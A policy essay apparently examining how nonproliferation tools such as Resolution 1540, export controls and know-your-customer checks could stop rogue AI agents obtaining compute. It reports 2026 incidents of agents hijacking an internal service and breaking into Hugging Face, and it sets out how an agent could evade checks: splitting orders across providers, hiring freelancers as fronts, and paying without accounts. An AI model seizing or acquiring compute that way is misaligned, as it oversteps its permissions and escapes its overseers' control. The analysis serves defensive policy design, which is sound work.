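The resolution defines a nonstate actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". An AI agent isn't an individual in the usual legal sense, but it could conceivably be an entity. An entity apparently doesn't need to exist in law, because the preamble refers to the groups on a UN terrorism list that includes al-Qaida, which had no legal existence as an organisation. But such groups consist of people, and the drafters in 2004 presumably had only them in mind. A court that accepted software as an entity would also have to decide whether 1,200 copies of a model exchanging messages were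 a single entity or separate ones.

Whether an AI agent counts as an "entity" under the resolution makes little difference, because the resolution puts duties on states, which then pass laws for people and companies. As with the Convention's criminal provisions, declaring an agent to be an entity wouldn't help the police stop it.

The definition could matter in one situation, where a firm knowingly sells compute to an agent that is trying to make a biological weapon. Paragraph 2 requires states to prohibit assisting a nonstate actor's forbidden activities, but the firm's lawyers might argue that software can't commit the main offence, so the firm hadn't assisted one. Legislators could avoid this argument by prohibiting the sale itself. Datan notes that Resolution 1540 doesn't rely on a definition of "terrorist", and a compute resolution could probably do without a definition of a rogue agent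 too.

A more serious difficulty is that ordinary companies would also count as nonstate actors, since they are entities that don't normally act on a state's behalf. If drafters copied paragraph 2 and replaced "nuclear weapons" with "large amounts of compute", they would prohibit OpenAI, Alibaba and most cloud providers from owning their data centres. The controls in paragraph 3 are a much better starting point, because they were designed for dangerous goods with lawful owners and lawful uses.

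Some AI chips may already fall under paragraph 3. The United States includes advanced ones on its export control list, and a weapons designer could use them for calculations, so they arguably fit the resolution's definition of "related materials." Governments don't appear to interpret the resolution this way. Even if they did, they would only have to keep the chips away from people building weapons, and building weapons is a small part of what a rogue agent might do with them.

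Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that the resolution fails to account for intangible AI technologies with both civilian and military uses. This is a fair criticism of the resolution's purpose, but perhaps less so of its wording, since its definition of related materials includes "technology". Stimson describes German and UN efforts to give universities and regulators guidance on technology that leaves a country without a physical shipment. A control list could also include model weights. This would restrict who receives them, but an agent already running on them could keep running.

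### Two duties rewritten for compute

Rewriting two of Resolution 1540's duties to cover compute helps show what a similar resolution would need. The wording and numbers below are illustrative, and no government has proposed them.

The first adapts paragraph 3(a), on accounting for and securing related materials:

> *All States shall require any person or company that controls more than 1,000 listed accelerators to record every job run on them, the limits set for that job and the hours it used, and to appoint an officer who must stop any job that exceeds its limits.*

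The second adapts the rules on assistance and financing in paragraphs 2 and 3(d):

> *All States shall prohibit any person or company from selling a customer more than 10,000 hours a month on listed accelerators, or paying for them on another's behalf, unless an identified person accepts responsibility for their use.*

Both drafts depend on a list of the chips they cover, because without one, "accelerator" might include the graphics chip in a games console. Chips, unlike plutonium, improve from year to year, so somebody would have to revise the list constantly. If it covered every chip at least as fast as Nvidia's H100, it might cover ordinary office computers within a decade or two. Manufacturers could also sell chips slightly slower than the limit, and customers could buy more of them. A limit based on total computing capacity would be harder to avoid than one based on the number of chips.

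Resolution 1540 left each government to write its own control list. The same approach for compute would produce different lists in different countries, and a provider could move its business to the country with the shortest list.

The drafts also need thresholds, and an agent might stay below them. Ten thousand accelerator-hours in a 30-day month is equivalent to about 14 accelerators running continuously. An agent that rented 13 from each of ten providers would have 130, and none of the providers would have to ask who was responsible. A lower threshold would make that harder but would add paperwork for students and small firms. The first draft partly avoids the problem because its threshold applies to everything the company controls. In a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, the records would have to include even a job that used one accelerator for an hour.

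Finally, someone has to be responsible, which is fairly simple when a company runs an agent on its own machines. But many AI developers rent their accelerators from cloud providers, so a duty on the chips' owner would fall on a provider that may see only a customer's account. The first draft therefore applies to whoever "controls" the accelerators, meaning whoever decides which jobs run. Under the second draft, an agent could hire a freelancer to sign the form, so providers would have to check that the person named could supervise the work, which is one of the harder problems in customer identification.

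| Kind of access | Duty to record and stop jobs | Duty to identify a responsible person |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | Applies, if the owner set clear limits | Adds nothing, since the owner is already known |
| Misappropriated | Applies, because the job has no approved record | Doesn't apply, because nobody sold anything |
| Rented | Applies to the customer only if it controls enough accelerators | Applies above the monthly threshold |
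| Hijacked | Applies if the victim controls enough accelerators | Doesn't apply, because the victim never agreed to a sale |

Only the first duty in Resolution 1540 is relevant to an agent that misuses accelerators its owner assigned to it. The rules on trafficking, brokering, exports and finance all concern transfers between parties, and this kind of misuse involves no transfer. Paragraph 3(a) requires states to secure items in "use" as well as in storage and transport. A duty to secure items in use has to fall on their lawful holder.

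If the first duty had been US law in June 2026, OpenAI would have had written limits for its ExploitGym tests. After the alert of 27 June, the responsible officer would have had to decide whether the scanning exceeded those limits and, if it did, stop the run. The officer could have misjudged the scanning, as the on-call staff did, but a named person would have been responsible for the decision and might have had to explain it to a regulator.

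The duty would come entirely from national law. A UN committee modelled on the one for Resolution 1540 might not learn for years whether a country had passed the law, and it would know nothing about individual computing jobs.

Whether every country needs the law depends on how an AI agent gets its compute. For assigned and misappropriated compute, laws in the few countries with the largest AI developers would cover most of the danger. An agent that can pay, however, needs only one lenient country with enough accelerators to rent, so a gap in one country's law could weaken the rules in all the others. The case for a Council resolution is therefore strongest for rented compute.

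### The Security Council on AI

No government is known to have proposed a resolution like 1540 for AI, though one may have raised the idea privately. So far the Council has held meetings and issued statements on AI.

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). At a third meeting, in September 2025, developing countries expressed worry about being left behind by AI. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised in a joint statement to keep following what AI means for the Council's work. According to a Stimson Center commentary, the statement took no position on AI governance because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in it.

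The Hugging Face attack brought the Council's discussion of AI much closer to rogue agents. On 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the speakers included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told ambassadors that AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human", and called on governments to license the most advanced systems. A licence would impose obligations on the developer, as the first redrafted duty does.

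France, which called the meeting, argued that AI is the Council's business because it makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That argument is about people who use AI to do harm. To impose duties on the owners of compute because of rogue agents, the Council would probably have to find that losing control of AI is itself a threat to peace. The Center's *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before the meeting, notes that the Council has barely developed its thinking on when AI amounts to such a threat. Resolution 1540 offers a precedent, since it treated a general danger as a threat without naming a country or an attack.

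The permanent members are further apart than they were in 2004. At the September meeting, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wanted shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), but it might still reject controls on chips. In a Council debate on 24 November, its ambassador Fu Cong warned against stretching the idea of national security too far and erecting technological barriers, elbalad.news' *الصين* reported. *Aware but Unwired* concludes that the permanent members don't agree enough even to create a new Council body for AI.

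Even milder texts such as presidential statements, which impose no new laws, have caused trouble. Earlier in September, the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, and Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) described the talks as reportedly tense, partly because of the language on new technology.

At the November debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, a multilateral framework with independent oversight, and accountability for the companies that build these systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He didn't ask the Council to impose any of this under Chapter VII. The United States and China could each veto such a resolution. The developers in the two 2026 cases are based in those two countries, so either government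 could require its own companies to record and stop jobs without waiting for the Council.

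## The A.Q. Khan network and the controls that followed

Resolution 1540 was partly a reaction to A.Q. Khan's sales network, which began with the kind of insider theft that nuclear plants now try to prevent. In the early 1970s Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco uses centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Khan was authorised to see some of the designs because his employer wanted him to translate them. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with copies of designs and the names of companies that made the parts. The Dutch plant still had its centrifuges, so an inventory check would not have revealed the theft.

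In 1983, a Dutch court convicted Khan in absentia of attempted espionage, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons. By then he was running Pakistan's enrichment programme and buying equipment for it across Europe. He later used many of the same contacts to supply Iran, North Korea and Libya. Laufer (2005) wrote in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that the full extent of these deals was unknown, which is probably still true.

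### How the network filled an order

Libya wanted a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that this required about a million parts. US and British investigators traced the work to roughly half a dozen key workshops in different countries, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The network chose each workshop for the part it could make, so a supplier might make thousands of identical rings without ever seeing a whole centrifuge.

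The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) is the best public account of one workshop in the network. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. In 2001 Tahir offered Scope, a Malaysian engineering firm with about 30 staff, a contract to make what he described as oil and gas components. He sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, to supervise production. The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium in grades that no export rule covered and made 14 types of part. It sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

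Scope's parent company, Scomi, told The Washington Times (2004) that the deal was worth $3.4 million and that the buyer, Gulf Technical Industries of Dubai, never said what the parts were for. It is also unclear who controlled the buyer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* names Tahir as the controlling shareholder, while the Malaysian police connected the firm with a British businessman and his son. One delivery note was addressed to Gulf Technical, but Tinner had the goods sent to a different Dubai company.

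The police accepted that Scope's managers knew nothing. They had some reason to be lenient, since the prime minister's son was a major shareholder in Scomi. But even Malaysia's own nuclear specialists, shown photographs of the parts, couldn't confirm a link to centrifuges. Staff had noticed that Tinner took back every drawing when a part was finished and erased the files from the factory's computer. He told them he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disk.

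Swiss investigators later found centrifuge drawings and nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to Tinner's family. Files like these are harder to confiscate than a container of parts because police can't be sure they have found every copy, and anyone trying to contain an AI model's weights has the same problem.

### What the seizure stopped

On 4 October 2003, Italian officials in the port of Taranto took five containers off the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. The Malaysian police's list of the contents adds up to 25,442 parts, about 2.5 per cent of RUSI's figure of one million. They included 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of the planned centrifuges, but none of the rotating components, which are the hardest to make.

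Intelligence agencies, rather than customs officers checking paperwork, found this cargo. According to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, a second-hand summary of press reporting, the CIA had penetrated the factory, and satellites tracked the shipment to Dubai, where the network relabelled it "used machinery". Tahir told the Malaysian police that the same ship carried other equipment for Libya's programme, which went through untouched, and that he sent another consignment two weeks later without difficulty. These claims need some caution, because he was a suspect and the Malaysian police had been annoyed by the attention to their country. If they are true, even an operation with excellent intelligence missed much of the equipment being shipped.

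Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. Its talks with Britain and the United States had started in March, before the seizure, so the seizure can't have caused them, though it may have sped them up. Tarvainen (2009), who ran the IAEA's unit for analysing nuclear trade, writes in *Unfair Trade* that the agency had noticed only weak signs of the programme and hadn't known whether they mattered.

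Few members of the network spent long in prison. Pakistan pardoned Khan the day after his confession and kept him under house arrest until 2009. Malaysia detained Tahir without trial and released him in 2008. South African courts gave suspended sentences to two engineers who had worked on the Libyan plant. Germany convicted one supplier in 2008, after an earlier trial had collapsed. A Swiss court convicted Tinner, his brother and his father in 2012, but none of them had to go back to prison. The family had passed information to the CIA, and the Swiss government had destroyed many of the files.

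Prosecutors needed evidence from several countries, and intelligence services wanted to keep some of it secret. Many of the sales were also legal. The Malaysian police concluded that Scope had broken no treaty and no Malaysian law, because the law did not cover such parts.

### Four ways to stop a purchase

Governments and the IAEA now use four main measures against networks like Khan's. All four had roots in earlier work.

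| Measure | Before the network's exposure | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Interception of shipments | The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003 | More states joined, and some agreed to faster boarding of their ships |
| Catch-all controls | The United States and European countries had them by the 1990s | The Nuclear Suppliers Group added them to its guidelines in 2004, and Malaysia passed a law in 2010 |
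| Analysis of procurement | The IAEA had studied Iraq's and Iran's programmes | The IAEA set up a specialised unit in November 2004 |
| Controls on financing | Governments had tightened rules on terrorist money after 2001 | Resolution 1540 and later international standards covered weapons programmes |

#### Interception

The Proliferation Security Initiative relies on existing law and gives its members no new legal powers. A member that learns of a suspicious cargo asks the government with authority over the ship to search it. This is usually the state where the ship is registered or whose port it is visiting. The United States proposed the initiative after Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen in December 2002 and Washington had to let it go because it found no legal ground to keep the cargo. More than 100 states have since endorsed the initiative.

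US officials presented the BBC China seizure as the first big success of the Proliferation Security Initiative, but John Wolf, then head of nonproliferation policy at the State Department, later described it as a separate effort. Members publish little about other interceptions, so it is hard to know how much the initiative has caught. It also depends on cargo passing through a place where a cooperating government can search it. Tahir said Khan had told him that centrifuges and uranium gas were flown directly from Pakistan to Libya, which gave other governments no stopover at which to search them.

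#### Catch-all controls

An ordinary export rule covers only listed goods. A catch-all control also requires a licence for unlisted goods if the seller knows, suspects or has been told by the government that they are for a weapons programme. The aluminium and machined parts at Scope were obvious candidates for such a rule. A Malaysian official with a tip from the CIA could have written to the company, and its managers could then no longer have claimed ignorance.

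In April 2003, a French ship carrying German aluminium tubes to North Korea unloaded them in Egypt at Germany's request. German officials had already warned the exporter that he needed a licence, and a court later sent him to prison. The warning made him much easier to convict. Without one, a catch-all control depends on what the seller knows, which may be very little if he asks no questions.

#### Analysis of procurement

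Buyers who want nuclear equipment in secret have to approach companies, some of which refuse to sell. In 2006 the IAEA began asking governments to share information about refused export licences and enquiries that companies had chosen not to fulfil. According to the IAEA, analysts compare the quantities, dates, names and addresses in this material with what states have declared, and follow up discrepancies with the state concerned. Five enquiries for vacuum pumps from the same address to firms in five countries might justify a question, even though a single enquiry would mean little.

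This is the one measure that doesn't depend on goods crossing a border, because an enquiry is informative even if nothing ships. Its weakness is that participation is voluntary. By the end of 2007 the agency had contacted about 20 states. Tarvainen wrote in 2009 that the agency still didn't regularly receive the export refusals that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group share with one another, and that he saw no sign that covert nuclear trade was decreasing. There is no public count of the networks his unit has uncovered.

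#### Financing

In 2012 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, told countries to freeze the assets of people under UN sanctions over the Iranian and North Korean programmes. Banks check their customers against the sanctions list and stop payments that match.

This works best after investigators have identified a network. Before then, the payment for Scope's parts would have looked like any other payment for machined aluminium. Tahir also said that about $3 million in cash, an Iranian payment for used centrifuges, arrived at a Dubai apartment in two briefcases.

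### Smuggled AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have responded by using front companies, much as Khan did. Secret shipments are hard to count, so estimates of the smuggling are uncertain. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in the previous year, with a median estimate of 140,000.

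Nvidia, by contrast, called the known diversion insignificant and "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The company sells the chips, so it has an interest in a low figure, and it was counting only the cases that officials and journalists had found. But the two positions are compatible, because the median estimate is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 20 million frontier chips in the world and still enough for several very large training runs.

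Three sets of prosecutions show how the trade works.

- In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling. The US Department of Justice says he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors allege that others in the wider operation relabelled chips with an invented brand, declared them as generic computer parts and helped arrange sham inspections, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025).
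- In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth about $2.5 billion, in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They include Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October. Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported.
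- Also in March, the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* accused three people of trying to buy chips from a Californian company and send them to China through Thailand.

The Super Micro indictment describes thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas that the defendants allegedly set up to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, according to Fox News. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Sun also helped to stage dummies for a Commerce Department inspector in December 2025, by which time the real machines were allegedly in China. An inspector who only counted the boxes would have got the right number, so inspectors would have to switch machines on or have each chip prove its identity cryptographically.

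These cases have moved faster than most of those against Khan's suppliers. An AI accelerator is a finished product on a control list, so a jury doesn't need an expert to explain what it is for, and many of the sellers are in the United States. But the cases include only people who were caught, so they don't show what share of the smuggling goes undetected.

### US law on tracking and remote access

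The rules have changed several times in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, began to consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In May it clarified that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever its office is, according to the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026).

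Tracking is not yet compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It would also require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected a diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared the act in December for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. Nvidia has said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its tracking software.

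According to Infobae, the bill would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans a stricter proposal in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting.

The bigger change for AI agents concerns rented compute. In a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export, because nothing moved to the customer, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could therefore rent time on them elsewhere, and data centres grew in Malaysia and its neighbours partly to serve them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

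A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of chip capacity, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

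Like a catch-all control, the new rule depends on what the supplier knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A data centre that won't say who its customers are puts the supplier on notice, so the supplier takes a greater risk by not asking questions. It is unclear whether the rule will survive. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that existing law gives BIS all the authority it claims, because BIS had supported a bill to provide that authority and Congress hasn't passed it.

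Under the rule, if a data centre starts using its existing chips to serve a restricted customer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs authorisation, even if the chips don't move, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Export law can therefore restrict the use of lawfully held hardware, which would be useful well beyond China policy.

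The current rule would hardly affect a rogue agent, because it depends on where the customer's parent company is headquartered. A different rule could make unauthorised use by software the forbidden change, but it would still bind only an owner who knew about the job. In both 2026 incidents, the developers learned what their agents were doing after the fact.

### An agent as the buyer

Suppose an AI agent has $400,000 and wants a computer that its developer can't switch off. It hires a freelancer to register a company, order a server with eight accelerators, and install it in a rented rack. Because the agent pays for the compute through a person, this case belongs with rented compute, even though the server is bought.

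The lessons of the Khan network apply quite well here. The agent can't carry a server, so it needs a freelancer, a seller, a delivery company, a landlord and usually a bank. Officials can warn any of them and monitor the bank account. Prosecutors can charge a freelancer who continues after a warning, and the fear of prison can deter the people the agent depends on even if it doesn't deter the agent.

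Suppliers' reports may be less likely to expose a rogue AI acquiring compute, because it might need far fewer orders than Libya did. Libya's plant took years of purchases from many firms, any of which might have become suspicious. If each order has an independent 1 per cent chance of prompting a report, the chance of at least one report is over 99 per cent with 500 orders but about 5 per cent with five. Enough accelerators to run a few copies of an existing model might come in a single delivery, and unlike centrifuge parts, they have millions of innocent uses.

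Export controls also would not cover the purchase if the seller, the freelancer and the rack were all in the same country. They might still help indirectly: if fewer advanced chips reach unsupervised data centres, an agent looking for a careless host has fewer to choose from. The size of that benefit depends on how many careless hosts there are in countries that can buy chips freely, which nobody seems to have measured.

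These measures are almost no use against the other three kinds of access, because the agent does not buy or ship hardware or make any payments. Checking a chip's location also helps little, because location is evidence about the chip's owner, and in these cases the owner is legitimate.

### Reports of suspicious orders

Sharing information about suspicious enquiries should be the easiest of the four nuclear measures to adapt, because it relies on what a supplier notices about a customer rather than where a cargo goes. The US Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would similarly let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors were thinking of China, but a provider could report odd behaviour without knowing whether a foreign company or a piece of software was behind it.

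An agent could stay below a reporting threshold by splitting its orders among ten providers. An office that received reports from all ten might notice that the accounts shared a payment card or ran the same program. However, the nuclear practice of reporting refused orders wouldn't be enough, since most of these orders would look normal and be accepted. Providers would have to share some information about customers they had accepted, which raises objections about privacy and trade secrets.

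False alarms would be a much bigger problem in screening compute orders than in screening nuclear exports. Suppose a rule flags 80 per cent of bad orders and 1 per cent of honest ones. A firm that makes specialised valves gets 200 enquiries a year, two of them from a weapons programme. The rule flags about two honest enquiries and one or two bad ones, and an export manager can investigate each. Cloud providers might together get a million orders a month, ten of them from rogue agents. The same rule would flag about 10,000 honest customers and eight agents, which is about one agent in every 1,250 reports. Checking customers' identities or flagging only combinations of warning signs could reduce the number of false alarms.

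Reports would also have to travel faster than they do between companies, governments and the IAEA. If OpenAI had immediately reported the takeover of its internal service in July 2026, and Hugging Face had immediately reported its break-in, an office receiving both reports would have had the information a week before OpenAI connected the two incidents. The reports would have come too late to prevent the break-in, but OpenAI could have started shutting down the research model a week earlier.

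A company could run the same system internally, where it wouldn't have to protect customers' privacy or persuade foreign governments. The staff who control the job scheduler, the password store and the network connections are in effect the agent's suppliers. When they refuse unusual requests, each refusal usually goes into a separate log and nobody thinks about it again. A team that saw every refusal could spot an agent asking several of them for accelerators, much as the IAEA's analysts look for a buyer trying one company after another. The team could then suspend the agent's credentials within minutes. This would help most against misappropriated compute, because an agent that uses only the accelerators it has been assigned doesn't need to ask for more, and so there would be no refusals to report.

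## Identity checks on customers who rent compute

A nuclear supplier should find out who will use a vacuum pump, and for what, before shipping it. A cloud provider can ask the same questions before it rents out accelerators. Customer identification, or know-your-customer, is therefore the closest AI counterpart of the controls that followed the Khan network. A provider also has an advantage over an exporter because it keeps its chips and can cut a customer off at any time, whereas nobody could recall a centrifuge part once it had reached Libya.

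### Five steps borrowed from banking

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government place similar duties on companies that sell computing power. The scheme has roughly five steps.

- Identify the customer: the provider records the company's registration, address and directors and checks them against government registers. It also names the people behind the company, meaning anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or has substantial control over it.
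- Verify the money: if the source of the customer's funds is unclear, the customer may have to explain it or lose access.
- Watch the use: the customer states a purpose, and the provider compares it with the accelerator-hours used and the way the chips are connected. Staff get a warning when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of a set threshold.
- Report: the provider tells the government about customers who fit a high-risk profile, such as a company on a sanctions list or one that wants far more compute than leading models usually need.
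- Suspend: a regulator can order the provider to pause or end the service.

Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with Chinese military access to American chips and with companies training very powerful models. But in a footnote, they imagined an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and looks for more compute to copy itself. They suggested that providers could hinder it by checking that every customer is a legitimate legal entity.

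Egan and Heim's full checks would start at about the amount of compute needed to train GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, at an estimated cost of $50 million. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, $50 million would rent 25 million accelerator-hours. An agent running on eight accelerators uses 192 accelerator-hours a day, so it would take more than 350 years to reach the threshold. Egan and Heim deliberately left the compute used to run finished models outside the scope of their scheme. They also suggested combining the scheme with a lighter check on all cloud customers, which would be much more useful against a rogue agent.

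### What the law requires

The US government has been working on the lighter check since January 2021, when an executive order meant to combat hacking required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify who was opening accounts. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposal on 29 January 2024.

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would require each US provider to collect identifying information about its customers and verify the identity of the foreign ones. Foreign resellers would have to do the same, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Providers would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, according to Baker Botts. The government could restrict malicious users' access through what Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg called "special measures". But an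 American freelancer who opened an account for an AI agent would only have to supply a name, which the provider would not have to verify.

It is unclear whether the department ever made this proposal binding. The proposed Cloud Security Act would make reporting suspected misuse voluntary, which suggests that providers had no general duty to report it.

The US export rule of 19 November 2026 leads to customer checks, but these concern nationality. According to Jones Day, chip suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether their customers come from China or other restricted countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule also covers services sold through intermediaries, so companies may need to know about their customers' customers.

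These techniques are useful for finding a hidden buyer. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by spreading work across several sites. But an agent with eight H100s would be far below the limit of about 760, even if it came from a restricted country.

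The European Union regulates AI mostly through requirements for AI systems. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires measures such as logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) reviews the Act along with EU rules on crypto-assets and on digital resilience in finance. None of the duties it describes requires cloud providers to identify their customers. The crypto-asset rules include expectations about money laundering, which might expose a person who exchanges an agent's cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

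Egan and Heim's 2023 survey of Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia found general AI policies but no requirement that compute providers identify their customers. Some of these governments may have introduced one since.

### What an agent would have to earn

An agent that rents compute also has to pay for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence, ending with an agent that funds itself and keeps running without human help. Such an agent is close to what Dean Ball calls a sovereign agent.

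| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks on compute that a sponsor pays for | The sponsor revokes its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn enough to pay its own costs | The host shuts down its machine or closes its account |
| 3. Replicating | Start copies of itself on new machines | People shut down copies faster than it starts them |
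| 4. Adaptive | Change its methods and code when platforms act against it | The same, but the agent adjusts to each countermeasure |

The agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its operating cost:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

At $2 an hour each, eight accelerators cost $384 a day. If the agent runs its own weights on them, this covers both model use and servers. If it also spends $30 a day on tools, $6 on transaction fees and $40 on redoing work, its total cost is $460 a day, or about $168,000 a year. Revenue of $450 a day would cover the accelerators, but the agent would still lose $10 a day.

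There is little evidence that agents can earn this much. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who said his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, or roughly 6 per cent of the cost in the example. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects, in which a leading agent successfully completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Models have improved a lot since then, so current agents would probably do better.

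Costs are also falling. The developer MiniMax reports that one of its models can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or 24 dollars a day, which the blog-writing agent could only just have afforded. An agent that pays per request to use a company's model doesn't need to rent accelerators. A rule limited to accelerator rentals wouldn't cover that agent, although the company running the model could still cut it off.

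An agent needs to break even only if it has to last indefinitely. The agent in the earlier example, which had $400,000, could rent eight accelerators for almost three years without earning anything. Stolen money would work just as well, so a provider can't assume that unprofitable agents will soon disappear.

### Why a funded agent still needs a host

Qu and colleagues point out, however, that no matter how much money a level 2 agent has, it still depends on a particular host or on an account that requires an identity check. If the host shuts down the machine, the agent stops. They call this dependence the choke point, and it is the best argument for making providers check their customers.

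The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of the skills an AI agent would need to get past identity checks. RepliBench, its 2025 benchmark, contains 20 evaluations of skills needed for self-replication, including passing customer checks at financial services and buying compute from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

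The 11 evaluations cover obtaining weights, obtaining compute, copying a model onto that compute and keeping it running there, so the 60 per cent figure is not a pass rate for identity checks. The top five models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining compute and money and struggled with the last two stages. This suggests that identity checks, at least in the simplified form tested, were not the hardest obstacle.

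AISI cautions that the tasks are easier than the real actions and that models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time, but over ten independent attempts it would have about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Providers could make repeated attempts harder by telling one another about suspicious applications they had refused. The test results are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

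Some companies are trying to make it easier for software to buy things. In *Beyond the Sum*, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025), who both work for Fewsats, complain that online services assume a human customer who fills in forms, enters a card number and types in a code sent to a phone. They treat these steps as a barrier that keeps AI agents out of useful markets and make the commercial case for removing it, but the same steps also slow down a rogue agent.

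The payment system x402 lets a program request a digital service, receive a price, pay in cryptocurrency and get the service without opening an account. This makes sense for a data query that costs a few cents. If providers sold accelerator-hours this way, they would have no account sign-up at which to check a customer's identity.

### Human fronts and careless providers

An AI agent that can't pass an identity check can pay someone who can. Online platforms already let agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. Rules about company ownership help against ordinary shell companies because investigators can usually find a hidden human owner. But if a freelancer registers a company for an agent, there is no hidden human to find, and the register may be accurate because the freelancer does own the company and the agent can't legally own anything.

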